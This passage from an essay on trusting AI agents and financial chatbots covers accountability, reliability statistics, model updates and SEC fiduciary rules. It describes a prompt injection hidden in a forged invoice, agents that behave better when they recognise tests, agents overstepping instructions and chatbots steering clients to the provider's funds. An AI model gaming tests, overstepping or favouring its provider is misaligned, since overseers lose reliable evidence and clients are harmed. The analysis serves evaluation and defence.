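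Answering for a decision also involves defending it and accepting good objections. If Maria pointed out that the scan was clear, an answerable agent would withdraw its excuse and look for another cause. If she wrongly insisted that her tax was not due until spring, it would not agree just to please her. If she showed that its method was bad, it would change how it handled the next bill. An agent that did all this would be answerable in a useful sense, and would answer for its decisions better than some people do.

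The agent still might not owe Maria the explanation. On one view that Cranefield and Oren mention, people are answerable for what they do because it is connected to their capacity for evaluative judgement. Ryan could say that an agent that revises its procedures lacks this capacity, while a defender of machine obligations could say that revising them is part of it. Even if the defender is right, the agent cannot pay Maria back, so the company should answer for the agent's explanations as well as its mistakes.

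### Testing whether accountability matters

Experiments could test some of these disagreements. Researchers could give copies of an agent a chance to gain 40 points by steering a client, and tell them that a check catches one case in ten. Some copies would lose 200 points if caught, and others 800. If penalties can deter the agent, it should cheat much less when the penalty is 800. It should start cheating again if the researchers tell it that the check has been switched off.

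Researchers could test whether guarantees replace trust or help to build it by randomly giving some clients of an agent a full refund guarantee for six months. After it expired, they could compare how closely the two groups checked the agent's payments. If the clients who had lost the guarantee checked more than the others, the guarantee had probably replaced trust. If they checked less, it may have helped them learn to trust the agent, or it may have made them careless. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by planting a few harmless errors and seeing who noticed.

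A study of human advisers could test O'Neill's claim about damage. One group would work to numerical targets, while another would explain a sample of its cases to an experienced reviewer. The study would need to compare the groups on something that neither the targets nor the reviews covered, such as whether clients had enough cash for a repair they had mentioned.

No such result would settle whether trust requires a party who can owe an explanation. On Nguyen's account, it does not. But if trusting the agent means it could wrong Maria by failing, the agent would need its own obligations as well as good explanations.

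## What evidence can show that a machine is trustworthy?

Maria needs to know whether her agent will pay the right accounts and choose funds for her benefit, whether or not it can owe her anything. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things that users may expect of an assistant: competence, the ability to do what it is supposed to do, and alignment, acting in line with the user's values and interests. Maria needs evidence of both, because a competent system can still serve someone else's interests.

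### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, apply the distinction to developers as well as assistants. A developer may lack the skill to build a safe agent, or it may have the skill but put its own profits first. Assessing each possibility requires different evidence.

| | The agent | The company that develops it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Its error rate on bills like Maria's | Its testing procedures and its record of finding and fixing faults |
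| Alignment | What it chooses when Maria's interests conflict with someone else's | How it earns money, what it has committed itself to, and what outside inspectors find |

A record without errors is mostly evidence of competence. If the agent pays 300 bills correctly, Maria learns that it can read bills. She learns little about whether it would put her interests first, because nobody stood to gain from misdirecting her water bill. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, although it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. That assistant might never get a booking wrong. A tester can find the bias only by looking at cases where the best choice for the user is not the most profitable one, and Maria's agent may face only a few of these each year.

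It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from missing information or misalignment. Suppose Maria tells the agent to keep her savings safe, and it buys long-dated government bonds, whose price can fall sharply when interest rates rise. The agent may have lacked information about that risk, or it may have been seeking a higher return. A tester could explain the risk and ask again. If the agent then picks something safer, it probably lacked the information the first time. If it describes the risk correctly and still buys the same bonds, the problem is more likely misalignment.

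Manzini and colleagues want evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee both. Evidence about design is not enough, because developers cannot foresee every way people will use an assistant. Developers' own reports are not enough either, because developers have commercial reasons to look good and the field has few settled standards. The paper recommends claims precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments went to the wrong recipient in June" meets this standard, unlike "our agent is safe". The paper adds that even good documentation can only signal trustworthiness, not prove it.

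### Machines as sources of knowledge

Maria's chatbot doesn't move money, so most of the evidence about it has to concern what it tells her. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, deals with AI systems as sources of knowledge. It requires such a system to be competent, to make claims that others can test, and to behave as an honest and careful person would.

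A competent system should get facts right and distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. For example, if the chatbot learns that the tax-free allowance has gone up, it should revise the withdrawal plan it based on the old figure.

Marchal and colleagues use the term "falsifiability" for the requirement that a system make testable claims. The system should be able to list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Suppose the chatbot advises Maria to delay selling some shares until January, and says it would advise otherwise if her income this year were below $30,000. A tester can enter an income below $30,000 and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the chatbot's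 stated condition did not accurately describe how it reaches its advice.

That test is useful because a model's written reasoning may be a plausible justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope researchers will eventually be able to trace the computation inside a model. They warn, however, that tracing methods may not work on the largest models.

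Their third requirement is epistemic virtue, which covers truthfulness, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising views in light of new evidence. For them, a system that reliably behaves in these ways serves the same purpose as an honest person would, whatever it is like inside. Ryan would not accept this as trustworthiness, but it is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to believe a chatbot about an exit fee.

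### Computational reliabilism

Nobody can follow every step by which a large model produces an answer, which raises the question of whether anyone can be justified in believing it. Philosophers had already discussed this problem for computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process epistemically opaque to someone who lacks access to all the steps of its justification and cannot check them all. A climate simulation is opaque to everyone, because checking each step would take longer than a human life, whereas a program that prints "hello world" need not be opaque to someone who knows how its processor works.

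Durán and Formanek reply that people do not need to check the steps. They draw on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people who believe a thermometer's reading could not explain how the thermometer works, but on this theory their belief is justified if the thermometer is usually accurate. Computational reliabilism applies the theory to computers. It holds that someone is justified in believing a system's outputs if the system is reliable, and that she can have evidence of its reliability without inspecting its workings.

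"Grounds for Trust," a 2018 paper by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, lists four sources of evidence that the results of a computer simulation can be trusted. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results fit the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold when the assumptions change. The third is the record of successes and failures with similar methods, and the fourth is the knowledge of the experts who build the system and judge its results.

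All four kinds of evidence are available for Maria's agent. Engineers can check that the payment software sends exactly the amount the agent requests, and compare the payments with bank statements. They can give the agent the same bill as a clear file, a photograph and a blurred scan, and see whether it pays the same account each time. They can look at how earlier versions performed, and an accountant can review a sample of the agent's decisions.

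These sources give Maria reasons to rely on the agent, but not conclusive ones. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls them "defeasible reasons", meaning that later evidence can weaken or overturn them. If the agent misdirects two payments in a week, a year of good results no longer justifies the same reliance on it.

### The case for transparency

Critics of this approach think a justified belief requires some knowledge of how the system reached its answer. Julian Newman argued that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, since people can find and correct errors in well-structured software. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a program from people working on other parts. Newman's argument is weaker still for a language model, because nobody wrote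 its behaviour as a set of modules that others could read.

Another reason to want transparency is that a system can get the right answers in a bad way. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a notorious example from 2016, in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell people with criminal records from people without them. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not merely memorised the photographs.

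Durán thinks nobody should believe that a stranger is a criminal because this network classifies them as one. Developers can produce a high score by choosing the data and adjusting the settings, and reading criminality from a face has no sound scientific basis. He argues that transparency would not help, because pointing to the facial features the network used only repeats how it got its answer. Under computational reliabilism, the network fails because it lacks other marks of reliability, such as support from accepted theory and acceptance by competent scientific communities.

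Durán is right to reject the network, but the example partly supports his opponents. An inspection showing that the network was responding to shirt collars or smiles would have exposed the fault at once. He concedes in a note that defenders of transparency could use explanations in roughly this way. Looking inside a system can therefore supply good evidence against a belief, even if it may not be necessary for justifying one.

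*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a different difficulty. Reliability depends on the set of cases, so when a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree, the one that is more reliable overall may not be the one to follow. A system that does better across all patients may do worse than the doctor with patients like the one being treated. Maria's agent may likewise make fewer mistakes than she does with bills in general but more with her property tax, because she knows that she appealed last year's valuation.

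### What 300 payments without an error show

Suppose the agent has made 300 payments for Maria without an error. If each payment has the same chance $p$ of going wrong, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance of $n$ payments in a row without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

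For 300 payments, the bound is about 1%. If the true error rate were higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than one in 20. Maria can't conclude from this alone that she should be 95% sure the rate is below 1%, because her confidence should also depend on what she knew about such agents beforehand.

An agent that makes 25 payments a month takes a year to make 300. Even if it makes no errors in that year, its error rate could still be 1%, which would mean an average of three mistakes a year. A single error in the 300 payments would raise the upper bound on its error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

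Maria's agent would have to make about 30,000 payments without an error to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, and that would take a century. A provider with 1,200 clients like her could record that many payments in a month, so its records are much better evidence than hers, if she has reason to believe them and the other clients' bills resemble her own.

Pooling the records can also hide a weakness. Suppose only two of Maria's 300 payments were for property tax. If tax bills are harder to read than water bills, only those two payments are relevant evidence about tax bills, and the bound for two payments is about 78%. The 30,000 payments may also not be independent. If 500 clients live in the same county and receive bills with the same confusing layout, the same misreading could affect them all.

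The formula also counts every error equally. An agent that sends a $40 phone payment to the wrong company has the same error rate as one that sends an $8,000 tax payment to the wrong place. A useful report would give separate error rates for large payments and for payments to new recipients.

For reliabilists, reliability involves more than past results. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist, meaning that it measures reliability by how often a system has been right. But Durán prefers to speak of a propensity, meaning what the system would do over a suitable range of cases. Maria also cares about future cases, and her record is evidence about them only if they are like the past ones.

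### Updates

The provider may change the model. If 200 of Maria's payments came before an October update and 100 after it, the new model's record supports a bound of only about 3%. If she has stopped questioning the agent, she may miss the change. Even if the provider announces it, she may not be able to tell how it has affected the agent's decisions, a problem that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls update opacity.

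Whether an agent's old record still counts after an update may seem to depend on whether it is still the same agent. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) proposes that an AI system remains the same if it has the same technical function, has to meet the same trustworthiness criteria, and keeps a compatible level of trustworthiness. He argues that requiring identical parts would be too strict, because developers have to retrain such systems and no retrained system would count as the same one.

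Ferrario's test suits some purposes, such as helping a regulator decide when an update to an approved diagnostic program is so large that the program needs a new approval. But Maria cannot use the test to apply the old model's record to the new one. She would first have to know that the new model is about as trustworthy as the old one, which is what she wanted to learn from the record.

It would help her more if the provider gave both models the same 300 bills, without sending any money, and compared the results. If the models agreed every time, the same formula would put an upper bound of about 1% on how often they disagree about bills of that kind. The provider could then check the unusual bills for problems, since an update is more likely to matter there.

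### Changing conditions and deliberate attacks

The agent can also become less reliable while its software stays the same. One cause is dataset shift, in which the cases a system meets come to differ from those it learned from. For example, the county might redesign its tax bill and print an old reference number where the account number used to be. An agent that had read the old design perfectly could then get every new bill wrong. Developers often respond by updating the model, which weakens the old record in a different way.

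Fraud is harder to allow for, because a fraudster does not send bills at random. Marchal and colleagues describe attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. A forged invoice might contain faint text telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. An agent that fails on only one invoice in 10,000 has a low error rate for ordinary invoices, but a fraudster who finds an invoice that fools it can send copies to every client.

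To learn how the agent copes with this, Maria would need results from people who were trying to fool it, and to know how hard they tried. Seeing it handle more ordinary payments would not tell her. If ten skilled testers tried for a month and failed, that would be more reassuring than 30,000 honest invoices.

### Behaviour under test

A test is poor evidence if the system behaves differently when it recognises one. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and reduced the pollution until the test was over. An AI agent could learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to, if training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests and the agent learns to recognise them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to get past a check that did not exist, so they were taking into account how someone might assess them.

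Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 10% of ordinary tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100 in a row. But if it recognised 90% of tests as tests and behaved perfectly in those, it would overstep in only 1% of all tests and have a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row.

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem, because an agent that recognised every test could pass 30,000 of them and still overstep in ordinary use. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or check a random sample of real tasks without warning if clients have agreed to this. If the agent oversteps much more often in the unannounced checks, its test results are misleading. Evidence from inside the model would be particularly valuable because it might show that the model was treating a situation as a test. This may be the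 best argument for wanting transparency as well as a record of reliable behaviour.

Failed tests are easier to interpret than passed ones. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model does not reliably stay within its instructions. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave better in it, so these failures suggest that the model would do at least as badly outside tests.

That inference has exceptions. A model may overstep because the test is so artificial that the model concludes nothing in it is real, or because the instructions are unclear about the limits. To judge how much the results count against the model, outsiders would need to know how often it overstepped, in what tasks, and how clearly the testers had stated the limits.

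The decision to shelve the model would also be some evidence about the developer. Shelving a product costs a company money, so it is a better sign of concern for users than a statement of principles. But a single decision can have several motives, including fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, and Maria would learn nothing directly from it about the models the company does release.

### Why people misjudge machines

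People often have to judge a system without evidence this good. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness, which depends on what the system is like, from perceived trustworthiness, which is the impression people form of it. Research shows that people form such impressions of one another quickly, from slight cues, and that irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. They seem to judge machines in a similar way. Observers even differ in how accurate they think the same system is.

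People misjudge machines in some predictable ways. They lose trust in an algorithm quickly after it makes a mistake, especially on a task they think is easy. Maria might trust an agent that misspelled her name in a greeting less than one that misread her tax bill without her noticing. Everett and colleagues also cite a preprint in which people judged chatbots that flattered them to be more intelligent and more moral.

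*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for an objective property of the system and others for the user's perception of it. If a company announces that a new design made its app 20% more trustworthy, Maria should find out whether the company measured the app's errors or asked customers how trustworthy it seemed.

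Explanations may not help people judge more accurately how trustworthy a system is. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether making a system interpretable raises people's trust in it. Interpretability need not always raise trust, since a clear explanation of a bad system ought to lower it. The more serious problem is that people may accept an explanation without using it to judge the answer.

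*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Later experiments suggest that the type of explanation matters. Showing people how much weight a model gave to each feature also had this effect, but showing them comparable examples helped them make better decisions. In a study of language models, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

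If the chatbot tells Maria that a fund has no exit fee "because it is designed for flexible investors", that explanation gives her almost no evidence that the answer is true. A link to the prospectus page that lists the fees would let her check it. This example doesn't show how many clients could judge more complicated advice.

### Machines that report their own reliability

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that developers should build AI that reports how reliable its answers are, preferably with an explanation, rather than try to make it morally trustworthy. A user needs to know when to follow the system and when to overrule it, and a machine that understood moral norms would not necessarily help her with that. They compare this reporting to metacognition, the ability of people and some animals to judge the quality of their own information.

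Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment to help staff decide whether to investigate. A score of 18 out of 20 should carry more weight if the tool is 80% confident in it than if it is 20% confident. They cite experiments in which confidence ratings helped people decide when to rely on an AI system. The ratings also affected whether people believed the system's predictions, provided that its stated confidence matched its performance.

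Stated confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers to which the system gives 90% confidence are correct. Suppose the chatbot gives 95% confidence to each of 100 statements about fees, but only 80 are true. If Maria checks only the statements with a confidence below 90%, she checks none of them and believes 20 falsehoods. She might have been more careful if the chatbot had given no figures. Marchal and colleagues report that current models tend to be overconfident.

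Good calibration is not enough either. Imagine two agents that each make 1,000 payments and get 30 wrong. One reports 97% confidence in every payment, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone find the errors. The other reports 99% confidence in 900 payments, of which nine are wrong, and 79% in the remaining 100, of which 21 are wrong. A client who checks those 100 payments catches 21 errors, while a client who checks 100 of the first agent's payments at random catches about three.

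Dorsch and Deroy blur this difference when they treat a measure called the F1-score as the system's confidence in a particular answer. The F1-score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the system's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

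Suppose an agent checks 1,000 invoices, of which 20 are forged. It flags 20 invoices, and 16 of those are forgeries. Its precision and recall are both 0.8, so its F1-score is also 0.8. That score describes the agent's performance on the whole batch. It is the same for an invoice with an obvious spelling mistake and for a nearly perfect forgery, so Maria cannot use it to decide which warnings to take seriously. For that she needs a separate probability for each invoice, which some systems can produce.

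Dorsch and Deroy could accept this correction and keep their proposal, but the stated probabilities would still have to be tested against another track record. Suppose the agent gives some payments a 99.9% probability of being correct. It would need to make about 3,000 of them without an error to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that at least 99.9% are correct. An update, a new type of bill or a clever forgery could make both the payments and the stated probabilities wrong.

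They limit their claim to systems trained on tasks with a ground truth, meaning a correct answer against which someone can check the output. Payments can be checked this way, but nobody can look up the best plan for Maria's retirement today, and the results may not be known until she is 90. General-purpose agents also take on tasks they haven't been tested on. Dorsch and Deroy say that trust between people is most useful in this situation. Someone might let her partner cut her hair for the first time because she knows he will be careful and stop if it goes badly. They think nobody should use an AI system for tasks it hasn't been trained on, but people already ask their agents to do new things every day.

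A confidence figure also doesn't show whose interests the system serves. A sales chatbot could accurately report that it was 98% sure a fund charged 1.5% a year and never mention a cheaper fund. Dorsch and Deroy themselves point out that a liar can be perfectly competent. Reporting reliability is a good way to correct misplaced trust in a system's competence, but judging its alignment requires other evidence.

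### Settling a dispute about one system

Suppose Maria thinks her agent is trustworthy and her son does not. They should first make sure they disagree about the same thing. She may mean that it pays bills accurately, while he may mean that it would favour the provider's own funds. They also need to specify the version of the agent, the tasks and the error rate each would accept.

They should agree on these before seeing any results, because a provider can keep testing until it gets a flattering result. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a trial of 300 payments without a mistake. If the provider runs 20 such trials, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be perfect, and it could publish only that one. An independent tester who registered every trial in advance would prevent this.

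| What they disagree about | Evidence that would support Maria | Evidence that would support her son |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30,000 recent payments by the current version with no errors, including many tax bills | Repeated errors on one type of bill |
| Loyalty to the client | It recommends the cheaper of two similar funds even when the provider earns more from the other | Its recommendations follow the provider's fees |
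| Resistance to fraud | Skilled testers with plenty of time fail to make it pay forged invoices | One forgery works repeatedly |
| Behaviour outside tests | Unannounced checks give the same results as announced ones | It oversteps more often in unannounced checks |
| Stated confidence | Its errors are concentrated among the payments it marks as doubtful | It is often wrong when it claims to be nearly certain |

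Maria and her son may also disagree about why the agent made a particular decision, such as selling one fund and keeping another. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The agent might record that it sold the fund because the annual fee had risen above 0.5%, and would otherwise have kept it. A third person should then be able to predict from the record what the agent will do when the facts change. If the tester lowers the fee to 0.3% and the agent still sells, Maria's son has good reason to reject its explanation. If the predictions keep coming true, he has less reason to call the explanations made up.

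He might accept all the results and still say that he does not trust the agent, because it does not care what happens to his mother. More trials would not change his mind, since he and Maria would now agree about what the agent will do. But if he also predicts that an agent that does not care about her will fail her when helping her conflicts with its target, a tester can check that prediction by setting up such a conflict.

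## AI as a financial adviser

Testers of AI financial advisers seldom need to invent conflicts of interest, because selling funds creates them. The fund that earns an adviser the most may not be the one that suits the client. Clients who need advice because they don't know which funds to buy can't easily judge the answer, and a bad retirement plan may look fine for 20 years.

Suppose a chatbot puts Maria's savings into a fund that returns, on average, 1.4 percentage points a year less than a similar one. Luck also makes the two funds' returns differ, typically by 5 percentage points in a single year. Over $n$ years, luck typically shifts the average gap by 5 divided by the square root of $n$. By the usual statistical standard, Maria could conclude from the returns alone that her fund was worse only if the gap were about twice that size:

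$$1.4 \ge 1.96 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 49$$

She would be 113. If high fees caused the gap, she could find them in the prospectus in a few minutes, provided she knew to look, but no document lists the faults of a badly designed plan.

This makes advice a hard test for theories of trust. Maria can learn much less from past results than she can with payments, so she has to depend more on the adviser's motives, his duties or the firm behind him.

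### Care and loyalty

American law makes investment advisers fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 establishes this duty but does not define it. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how it understands the law in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

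The duty of care has three parts. An adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, given her objectives. When he arranges her trades, he must seek good terms, a duty lawyers call best execution. He must also provide advice and monitoring throughout the relationship. The duty of loyalty requires him to eliminate or disclose every conflict of interest that might incline him "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that is not disinterested. Any disclosure must be full and fair enough for the client to give informed consent.

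The word "unconsciously" matters for software. An adviser who sincerely believes that commissions never influence him must still disclose them, because the duty depends on the conflict, whatever his motives. A firm therefore can't excuse a chatbot's bias by saying that the chatbot meant no harm. In this respect the duty is closer to Hawley's account of trust than to Baier's. The SEC also notes that some claims under the Act require scienter, roughly an intent to deceive, but that others require only negligence. It could bring a negligence claim even if nobody at the firm wanted the chatbot to mislead Maria.

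Software can do much of the work that these duties require, but some of it only a firm can do.

| Duty | What software can do | What only a firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in the client's best interest | Ask about her goals and compare funds against them | Decide what the software is for, and withdraw it if it gives bad advice |
| Best execution | Compare prices and brokers' terms | Turn down brokers who offer it favours |
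| Monitoring | Review her funds every day | Agree how long the service will last, and keep it running |
| Loyalty | Follow a rule against favouring the firm's own funds, and display disclosures | Give up the extra income, or disclose it and accept that she may refuse |

Software might satisfy parts of the duty of care better than a person could, because it can reread every client's file each morning and a human adviser with 100 clients can't. The duty of loyalty is different because it forbids advisers from putting their own interests first, so it applies only to someone who has interests. A chatbot's lack of greed does not make the service loyal, because the firm offering it may still put its own interests ahead of the client's.

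The SEC also describes a fiduciary as someone who adopts the client's goals, a phrase it takes from the legal scholar Arthur Laby. Software comes closer to meeting that description. If Maria tells the chatbot that she now cares less about income and more about leaving money to her son, it can revise the whole plan. But the chatbot may start pursuing the firm's goals just as readily if the firm changes its instructions overnight. A human adviser given such instructions can object, warn his clients or resign.

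The interpretation covers investment advisers, but it is less clear who counts as one when the advice comes from a general-purpose chatbot. The SEC set aside the question of how far the Act applies to "impersonal" advice, which does not claim to meet a particular person's needs. Advice from a chatbot that asks about Maria's age, savings and plans is hardly impersonal, but the chatbot's provider may still deny being in the advice business. In a December 2025 speech, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, acknowledged unresolved issues about liability for AI agents and their registration, according to the 40 Act Blog. He asked whether an agent might itself have to register, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Registering the agent would help Maria little unless someone able to compensate her was also liable for it.

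### True statements and hidden conflicts

A chatbot can favor its provider without saying anything false. Suppose a firm allows its chatbot to recommend only 40 funds, all of which pay the firm. The chatbot picks the best of the 40 for a client's needs and describes it accurately. A tester who looked for bias among those funds would find none, because the conflict of interest is in how the firm chose the list. To detect it, the tester would have to compare the recommendation with funds that aren't on the list.

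A conflict of interest can also arise without anyone planning it. The firm might repeatedly test two versions of the chatbot's wording and keep whichever brings in more deposits. After 100 rounds, the chatbot may rarely suggest that a client pay off her credit card first, because clients who do so deposit less. Everything it writes could still be true, and nobody at the firm might have noticed that it now seldom gives this advice.

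Sales figures can raise suspicions of this kind but can't confirm them. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* reports that shoppers who used Sparky, Walmart's AI shopping assistant, had baskets almost 40% larger on average than those who browsed normally. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, reasonably cited the figure as a reason to ask whether such assistants work for the customer or the retailer.

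Shoppers who use the assistant may have differed from ordinary shoppers before they opened the app. Suppose each shopper either does a weekly shop for $120 or buys a few items for $40. If half the ordinary shoppers are doing a weekly shop, their average basket is $80. If 90% of assistant users are doing one, perhaps because they have longer lists, their average is $112, which is 40% more, even though the assistant in this example has not changed what anyone buys.

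Walmart could separate the two explanations by giving some shoppers access to the assistant at random. Even if those shoppers bought more, the assistant might have reminded them of ingredients they would otherwise have gone back for. Clearer evidence of disloyalty would be the assistant recommending the more expensive of two equivalent products, or shoppers returning more of what it had suggested. The same caution applies to financial advice. If a chatbot's clients invest more than other people, it may be pushing them to invest, or it may attract people who had already decided to invest.

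### The SEC's proposal and its withdrawal

In 2023 the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* proposed rules that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate certain conflicts of interest built into their technology, or neutralise their effect. This was stricter than the 2019 interpretation, which lets advisers keep a conflict if they disclose it and the client gives informed consent. Under the proposal, a firm that earned more from one fund might have had to stop its software from taking those earnings into account, even if it had disclosed the conflict.

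The SEC argued in a fact sheet that technology could spread the harm from conflicts more widely than before. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, insisted in the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that firms must not put their own interests first, regardless of the technology they use. There is a good case for requiring more than disclosure. To consent to a conflict, Maria has to understand how it affects the advice she gets, and a sentence saying the firm "may receive payments from some funds" does not tell her that. If the bias came from 100 rounds of adjusted wording, the firm itself might not be able to explain the effect to her.

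The proposal's weakness was its breadth. According to a summary on JD Supra, it would have covered any algorithm, model, "correlation matrix" or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, when a firm uses it in dealing with investors. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) points out that even some spreadsheets would have counted. A planner who used a spreadsheet to show Maria how long her savings might last could have fallen under a rule meant for far more persuasive technology. A narrower rule could have covered only systems that converse with clients or adapt to their behaviour, although firms would then have argued about which systems those were.

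The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the agency will not issue a final rule and would have to make a new proposal if it wanted one. Advisers' fiduciary duty did not change, so they still have to eliminate or disclose their conflicts.

According to the article on Mondaq, the SEC is likely to examine AI mainly through the duty of care from now on. Examiners may ask whether a firm understood, tested and supervised its software. Employees should be able to give a fuller explanation than "the model likes this stock", and to recognise when the software is failing. The firm should also keep a record of what the software is for and any material changes to it.

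Understanding, testing and supervising a chatbot are good ways to find out whether it is incompetent, but they are poor ways to find out whether it puts the firm's interests ahead of the client's. A firm could do all three with a chatbot that sells expensive funds, and might have used the tests to make it better at selling them. If examiners asked only about the duty of care, such a firm could do well.

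The SEC's examiners still plan to check some aspects of advisers' loyalty to clients. The National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that, under priorities published in October 2026 for the next fiscal year, examiners will check whether firms describe their AI accurately, whether their controls match what they tell investors, and whether algorithms give advice that fits investors' profiles. Two funds that hold the same shares could both fit Maria's profile even if one cost 15 times as much, so the last check alone might miss that kind of steering. But Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026) reports that examiners will also look at costs and economic conflicts of interest, so the checks together could catch it. Protecting older investors and people saving for retirement also remains a focus.

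They can do so only at firms the examiners visit. The examiners oversee more than 34,000 firms and other bodies, according to Newsfile's *SEC Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). Proskauer thinks examiners may find more problems once they use AI themselves, though the SEC has not said when that will happen.

Officials have meanwhile encouraged firms to use AI. In January 2026 Daly said that advisers could use it to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but that AI which both advises and acts should not replace human judgement. NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* notes that he was speaking only for himself, and contrasts him with the much more cautious Gensler. In February he imagined a fund company offering an AI agent to answer investors' questions about fees and conflicts in plain English. Cadwalader's *SEC Director Encourages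 AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (2026) reports that he called the resulting questions about liability "solvable" and previewed no new rules.

Jarvis (2026) reports that by October the division's director was blunter, telling advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" because guidance might be "too limited and too late". He may well be right about the pace of regulation. But Wolk (2026) observes that the standards for advisers are based on the assumption that human judgement drives every recommendation. If firms have to work out for themselves how those standards apply to chatbots, the firms with the largest conflicts of interest will have the most to gain from a lenient interpretation.

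### An experiment with AI advisers

Studies of AI financial advice have to separate the quality of the recommendations from how well clients use them. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* by having people talk to chatbots about shares. They recruited, through a university, 64 people interested in investing and analysed results from 60.

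Each participant played an investor from a short story, such as a cautious investor who wanted regular dividends. The story implied three preferences. The chatbot asked questions to find out what the investor wanted, and then discussed four companies' shares, one company at a time. The participant then ranked the four companies by how much he or she wanted to invest in them. A financial expert had already scored each company by how many of the three preferences it met.

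Every participant tried two versions of the chatbot. For 29 of them, a plain version had no information about the investor, while a personalised version had a profile based on the first conversation. For the other 31, both versions were personalised but had different personalities. One was extroverted, agreeable and open, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. The other had the opposite traits.

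Takayanagi and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's correlation. If $d$ is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings, and there are no ties, the formula for four companies is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. Swapping the best company with the third best gives 0.2.

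| Version of the chatbot | All participants | Chatbot had understood the investor | Chatbot had misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised and extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised and conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

In the table, "had understood" means that the chatbot correctly identified more than half of the investor's preferences. When it misunderstood an investor's preferences, participants did worse on average than if they had ranked the companies at random. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a chatbot with a wrong profile actively directs people to the wrong shares.

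That is plausible, but some participants also confused growth shares with value shares, which could have distorted both the profile and the final ranking. Leaving out the people who understood least may therefore explain part of the improvement from 0.11 to 0.48. An experiment could separate these causes by randomly giving each participant's chatbot either a correct profile or a deliberately wrong one.

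The figures also measure how well the shares matched the stories, not whether they made money. The model was Llama-3.1 8B, which was small even for 2024, when the experiment took place. A current model would probably detect more of the contradictions that this one handled badly. For example, one investor wanted shares in consumer discretionary companies but no shares that rise and fall with the economy, as those companies' shares do.

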